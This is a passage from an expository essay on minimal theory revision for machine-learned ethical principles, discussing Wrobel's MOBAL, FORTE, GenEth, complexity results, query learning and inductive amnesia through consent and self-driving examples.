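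The oddest defect is that the revised theory answers every question. Since the old theory implied that Ann consented, it also implied two weaker statements, "Ann consented or Ben is a minor" and "Ann consented or Ben is not a minor". Together these imply that Ann consented, so the program must remove one of them, but if it removes as little as possible, it keeps the other. Once it adds that Ann did not consent, the remaining statement settles whether Ben is a minor. The same argument works for any other question, so a single verdict about Ann would leave the program with a complete theory of the world. Wrobel, following Gärdenfors, calls such a theory a "besserwisser", or know-it-all.

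He therefore applies the postulates to the written rules and not to everything that follows from them. Each statement in the new theory must be an old statement or a more specific version of one. This allows two revisions in Ann's case. The program can keep the statement "Ann signed" and change the rule to "anyone who signed, except Ann, consented", or it can keep the rule and weaken "Ann signed" to "if Ann consented, she signed". The second looks strange, but it satisfies recovery, because if the ethicists later decide that she did consent, the program can again conclude that she signed. Either revision also removes the permission to disclose her records, since the reason for it is gone.

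Wrobel's method removes particular uses of a rule, which avoids some unnecessary changes to the theory. Suppose a theory states that every patient on the ward consented, and that a joint study may go ahead if Ann and Ben both consented. The theory therefore permits the study, but the ethicists reject it. If the program revises the first statement, it makes an exception for Ann or for Ben, because one exception is enough. A cruder method that tracked only which statements were used in the faulty proof would make exceptions for both.

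Wrobel proves that no revision satisfying his postulates is more general than the one his method finds, given the same choice of what to blame. The method takes that choice as given. His program, part of a system called MOBAL, asks the user to choose or proposes the revision that sacrifices the least confidence, and he notes that Shapiro's questions to an oracle could also settle the choice. Brewka, Mailly and Woltran leave even the meaning of "minimal" to the user, who can ask for a revision close to the old clauses or close to what those clauses imply.

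An exception for Ann doesn't cover the next patient who signs under threat. Wrobel recognises that lists of exceptions can become long, possibly infinite. When a list grows too long by a plausibility criterion the user sets, MOBAL searches for an extra condition to replace it, perhaps "acted freely". This changes the rule more than the existing cases require, so that the rule can also handle new ones.

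### What a program can promise

Each of FORTE's operators makes a small change, but FORTE's scoring doesn't account for distance from the old theory. The program always terminates, though not necessarily with the smallest repair. Richards and Mooney say that guaranteeing the smallest repair appears computationally intractable for any realistic theory language. Wogulis's program, A3, uses distance to choose between repairs but isn't guaranteed to find the best one. GenEth starts afresh each time, with no guarantee that the new principle will stay close to the old one.

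The difficulty extends beyond these programs. In *The Complexity of Theory Revision*, Greiner (1999) studies how hard it is to find the most accurate theory that a program can reach by a limited set of changes. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can always do this in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. He takes this to justify hill climbing of the kind FORTE does.

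*Theory Revision with Queries* (Goldsmith, Szörényi and colleagues, 2003) restates Greiner's result for repairs of a given size. Deciding whether any theory within d edits of the old one fits a set of labelled examples is NP-complete, and even finding one that agrees with, say, 90 per cent of them is too hard in general. The proof applies when d is at least on the order of the square root of the theory's size, which is about a hundred edits for a theory of 10,000 conditions. In *The Complexity of Revising Logic Programs* (1999), Greiner proves similar results for "impure" programs, where the task may be to put the rules in the best order. Order also matters in legal codes where the first applicable rule takes precedence. These results are no obstacle for a driving principle with three clauses, where a short argument by hand shows that four edits is the minimum.

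Goldsmith and colleagues avoid the hardness results for small repairs by letting the program ask questions. In a membership query, the program makes up a case and an expert gives the verdict. In an equivalence query, the program presents a whole rule, and the expert either confirms it or supplies a case that the rule gets wrong.

Made-up cases allow a binary search. Suppose the ethicists approve disclosure for one patient and reject it for another, and the two records differ in 64 yes-or-no features. The program describes a hypothetical patient who matches the first record on 32 of those features and the second on the other 32. Whatever the ethicists decide about this patient, one of the two original patients has the opposite verdict and differs from the hypothetical one in only 32 features. The program repeats the step with that pair, and after six questions it has an approved case and a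 rejected case that differ in a single feature. It never has to ask about the features the two original records share, even if there are thousands.

That is why the number of questions can depend mainly on the number of errors. For rules in which no feature appears more than once, Goldsmith and colleagues need a number of queries proportional to e log n, where e is the number of edits separating the old rule from the right one and n is the number of features. The known method for learning such a rule from nothing needs on the order of n³. However, their revisions of these rules only delete things. Goldsmith and Sloan (2005), in *New Horn Revision Algorithms*, observe that deletions are easier than additions in both theory and practice, and give methods that handle both for two kinds of theory. With m clauses, the bounds are:

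| Kind of theory | Order of the number of queries |
|---|---|
| No rule's conclusion is a condition of another rule | e · m³ · log n |
| No two rules have the same conclusion | m⁴ + e · (m³ + log n) |

Even a small theory of consent can fall outside both classes. Suppose disclosure depends on consent, and consent depends on a signature. Then one rule's conclusion is another's condition. If a patient can also consent by agreeing before witnesses, two rules have the same conclusion. Goldsmith and Sloan left the general case open.

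GenEth's principles have a different form. Each comparison, such as "harm ≥ 1", is a yes-or-no condition, and the principle is a list of alternative clauses, each requiring several conditions to be true, which logicians call a monotone DNF formula. In *Theory Revision with Queries*, Goldsmith, Sloan and Turán (2002) give an efficient method for revising such formulas when the number of clauses is limited, and prove that some are hard to revise when it is not. A principle short enough for an ethics board to read would be within any reasonable limit. But the only additions these methods allow are new conditions in existing clauses. Goldsmith and Sloan say they had not considered adding a clause, and the driving principle needs at least one new clause to cover Cases 5 and 6.

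Ethicists could answer membership queries, though some of the hypothetical patients would be very odd. Equivalence queries are harder. Goldsmith and Sloan imagine an oncologist who looks over the finished model and objects that it relies on a misleading symptom. An ethicist would have to do the same for a moral principle, and also recognise the right one when it appeared. Goldsmith and Sloan's alternative is to use the rule and wait for evidence of a mistake, which in a car might be an accident.

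### Exact solvers and the rules of institutions

When a problem is small enough, a program can prove that it has found the best answer. ILASP, by Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda, searches a set of possible rules that the user defines and returns a shortest combination that fits the examples. Popper, by Andrew Cropper and Rolf Morel, tries programs in order of size and uses each failure to rule out others. If "speed ≥ 1" covers the negative of the hospital case, so does any principle that contains this clause or a more general one, and Popper can exclude them all at once.

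Without such shortcuts, even the driving problem would be too large to solve. Five duties with these ranges allow 18,225 different clauses, and there are about 17 billion billion ways to choose five of these clauses. In 2025 Cropper and colleagues added a step that, before the search begins, removes rules that can't belong to any best solution. The solver still proves only that a repair is the best within the limits the user sets, so if those limits exclude the best repair overall, it will settle on a worse one.

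These solvers normally minimise the length of the rules. To make a solver minimise change instead, a user can attach a switch to each condition of the old rules and set a penalty for every switch the solver turns off and every condition it adds. Domenico Corapi, Alessandra Russo and colleagues took a similar approach in 2011, using inductive logic programming to revise the rules of virtual institutions, which set out what participants in a computer system may and must do. The designer describes a sequence of events and the outcome it should have, and the program proposes new rules or changes to the existing ones.

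It is the closest precedent for repairing an ethical principle from judged cases. The oracle is in a much stronger position than an ethicist, though, because the designer of an institution has the authority to decide what its rules should allow. Ethicists who judge a dilemma are supposed to be reporting something they could get wrong.

In 2012, Duangtida Athakravi, Corapi and colleagues addressed the problem of choosing among equally good revisions. Their program compares the consequences of the alternatives so that the designer can choose by outcome. The driving principle illustrates the need for this. The hand-made repair used the lowest bound that worked in each place, but varying the bounds gives 32 principles, all exactly four edits from the old one and all consistent with the six cases. In the autonomy clause, the harm bound can be −1 or 0 and the speed bound anything from −3 to 0.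 The new harm clause can start at 1 or 2, and the new speeding clause at 3 or 4.

One further case would rule out most of the 32 principles, whichever action the ethicists favour. In this case, a driver with no excuse is speeding somewhat less recklessly than in Case 5, so taking control has the differentials (0, 0, −2, 3, 0). If the ethicists favour taking control, 12 principles remain, compared with 4 if they favour leaving the driver alone. The other 16, including the hand-made repair, rank the two actions equally or give no preference, so either verdict refutes them.

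### A patient in a speeding car

Suppose the driver in Case 3, on the way to hospital with a passenger, goes far over the speed limit. Taking control is now 4 better on speed instead of 2, and still 2 worse on harm. The differentials are (0, 0, −2, 4, −2).

| Principle | Clause for taking control | Clause for leaving the driver alone | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-case principle | None | Autonomy clause | Leave the driver alone |
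| Hand-made repair | speed ≥ 3 | harm ≥ 1 | Tie |
| GenEth's principle | None | harm ≥ 1 | Leave the driver alone |

The repaired principle and GenEth's both fit all six cases. But the repaired principle would allow a car to slow down a driver whose passenger needs a hospital, because its speeding clause lacks GenEth's condition on harm.

GenEth's method ignores the old principle but preserved the old verdict in this case, while the method designed to change as little as possible altered it. Every four-edit repair, not just the hand-made one, produces this tie, because a new speeding clause made with a single edit has no room for a condition strict enough to protect the patient. Adding that condition takes a fifth edit, so any repair that a program could prove minimal would leave it out.

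The six verdicts don't settle the case. The driver's excuse is as good as in Case 3 but the speeding is worse, and the ethicists haven't said how much speeding a medical emergency excuses. The harm score is supposed to include the danger to other people from a car going that fast, so a differential of −2 means that slowing down would do more harm overall. Most ethicists would presumably want the car to leave the driver alone. GenEth reached that answer because of how it happened to search, and other bounds would also have fitted the cases. The case is stronger evidence against counting edits than for starting again.

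### Which clauses should be hard to change

A program can give some edits more weight than others. Wogulis's distance gives the same total of four edits whether the repair keeps "collision ≥ 1" and adds "harm ≥ 1" or turns the first clause into the second. An ethics board would see a large difference, because the second repair removes a clause it had approved. The board could add a penalty for losing an approved clause, and another for any new clause that may favour an action causing much more harm. If the second penalty is greater than one edit, "speed ≥ 3 and harm ≥ −1" has a lower total than "speed ≥ 3", and the tie over the speeding ambulance substitute disappears.

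MOBAL's preference for losing as little confidence as possible is a scheme of this kind, and FORTE's protected clauses are the extreme version, since they can't be changed at all. The weights could instead go on the verdicts, so that changing the verdict in a case where someone may die would count for more than changing it in a case about drifting slightly out of lane. Either way, the board would have to make moral judgements about what matters to set the weights, and it couldn't use the judged cases to check whether those judgements are right. The weights might also give the most protection to whatever the program happened to learn first.

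Wogulis gives several reasons for making small changes even without weights. Small changes are parsimonious, and an expert who understood the old theory is more likely to understand the new one. The revised theory also keeps its intermediate concepts, so its explanation of a decision can refer to consent, where a rebuilt theory's might list a dozen raw facts. In ethics, fairness is another reason. If a hospital's principle changes more than it has to, a patient in April may be treated differently from one in the same position in March, even though no judged case called for the difference.

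These reasons apply only if the old theory is worth keeping at least in part. Wogulis accepts that an entire theory sometimes has to be discarded, and compares this with what the historian of science Thomas Kuhn called a paradigm shift. Moral views can also need to be replaced entirely. If a hospital began with a principle that gave no weight to the wishes of disabled patients, a program that made the smallest repair after each complaint might add a long list of exceptions without correcting the original mistake.

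Small repairs can also correct a theory's verdicts without recovering its original rules. Wogulis tested this on the "Moral Reasoner", a set of rules by the psychologist Thomas Shultz for deciding whether somebody is to blame for a harm. He introduced between one and eight random errors into the rules, then had A3 revise them using 100 cases labelled by the undamaged version. He ran ten trials at each level of damage he tried. The damaged rules averaged about 88 per cent accuracy with one error and about 72 per cent with eight. After revision, accuracy was above 96 per cent at every level.

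But the revised rules were more edits away from the original, correct rules than the damaged rules had been. A3's changes got the cases right in other ways. This may not matter for predicting blame, but someone who wanted to know why a person was to blame would get an explanation based on rules that differed from the correct ones.

Wogulis also warns against assuming that the theory is what needs repair. Shultz's rules matched the outcome in 84 per cent of a set of English and American legal cases and 97 per cent of cases that anthropologists had recorded in traditional cultures. The disagreements might come from errors in the rules, but they might equally come from courts that decided wrongly or from reducing a complicated case to a few attributes.

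### When small changes never arrive

A conservative learner can fail to reach a correct rule that a less conservative learner would find. One way this happens is that the learner keeps adding exceptions to its current rule. Suppose that signing under threat never counts as consent, and that a program handles each threatened patient by adding her name to a list of exceptions. There is always another patient, so the list keeps growing and the program never identifies the rule in the limit.

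Other failures happen even when there are only a few rules to choose from. Some methods of belief revision rank possibilities from most to least plausible and adopt the one at the top. When new information arrives, the most conservative of these methods finds the highest-ranked possibility that fits it, moves that possibility to the top, and leaves the rest of the ranking unchanged. Alexandru Baltag, Nina Gierasimczuk and Sonja Smets call this minimal revision, and have proved that it can't learn everything that is learnable.

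The driving cases show how it goes wrong. Suppose the program considers three rules and ranks the simplest first: never take control, always take control, and GenEth's five-clause principle. Only the five-clause principle fits all six cases.

| Case | Verdict | Ranking afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave the driver alone | never, always, five-clause |
| 2 | Take control | always, never, five-clause |
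| 3 | Leave the driver alone | never, always, five-clause |
| 4 | Take control | always, never, five-clause |
| 5 | Take control | always, never, five-clause |
| 6 | Take control | always, never, five-clause |

After Case 2, the best-ranked rule that fits the new verdict is "always take control". Case 1 has already refuted this rule, but the ranking doesn't record that because Case 1 left the order unchanged. Each step changes the ranking as little as possible, but however many times the ethicists repeat the six cases, the program will keep swapping between the two extremes and the correct rule will stay at the bottom of the list.

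In 1999 the philosopher Kevin Kelly found this kind of problem in several strict methods of minimal change and called it inductive amnesia. A learner using these methods could learn to predict the future only by losing the ability to remember the past.

Two less conservative methods get the driving example right after two cases. One deletes every rule that a verdict contradicts. Case 1 removes "always take control", Case 2 removes "never take control", and the five-clause principle remains. The other, lexicographic revision, moves all the rules that fit the new verdict above all those that don't. Case 1 puts "always take control" last. Case 2 then puts "never take control" last and the five-clause principle first, where it stays after every later case.

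Minimal revision would have succeeded in this example with a better starting order, since a program that ranked the five-clause principle first would never have left it. In other cases, no starting order works. Suppose a hospital keeps records only of disclosures it has approved, and its policy is one of three: disclose to relatives only, to researchers only, or to both. If "both" ranks above "relatives only" and the true policy is "relatives only", the program adopts "both" as soon as it sees a disclosure to a relative, and no later record contradicts it. The same is true of "researchers only", so "both" has to rank last. But if "both" ranks last and is the true policy, the program switches between the other two as the records alternate, and never reaches it. A program that deletes refuted policies finds the true one in all three cases, as long as "both" starts last.

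Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets prove that deletion and lexicographic revision can each learn anything that is learnable, given a suitable starting order and only true observations. If some observations are false, a single mistaken verdict can make deletion discard the correct rule. Lexicographic revision never discards a rule, so it still succeeds if there are finitely many errors and the ethicists eventually correct each one.

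FORTE and GenEth avoid inductive amnesia because they store the cases and check each new rule against all of them. The problem would return if a hospital deleted old cases, perhaps to protect patients' privacy, and kept only the current principle. Even small revisions to the principle might then bring back mistakes that earlier cases had exposed.

Minimal change doesn't always conflict with convergence. Wrobel describes a method by Charles Ling that replaces a refuted clause with all of its immediate specialisations. Each step gives up as little generality as possible, so the program can't skip a correct rule, and the method identifies the rule in the limit. But it shares the defects that Wrobel found in keeping every possible consequence, including conclusions about whether Ben is a minor.
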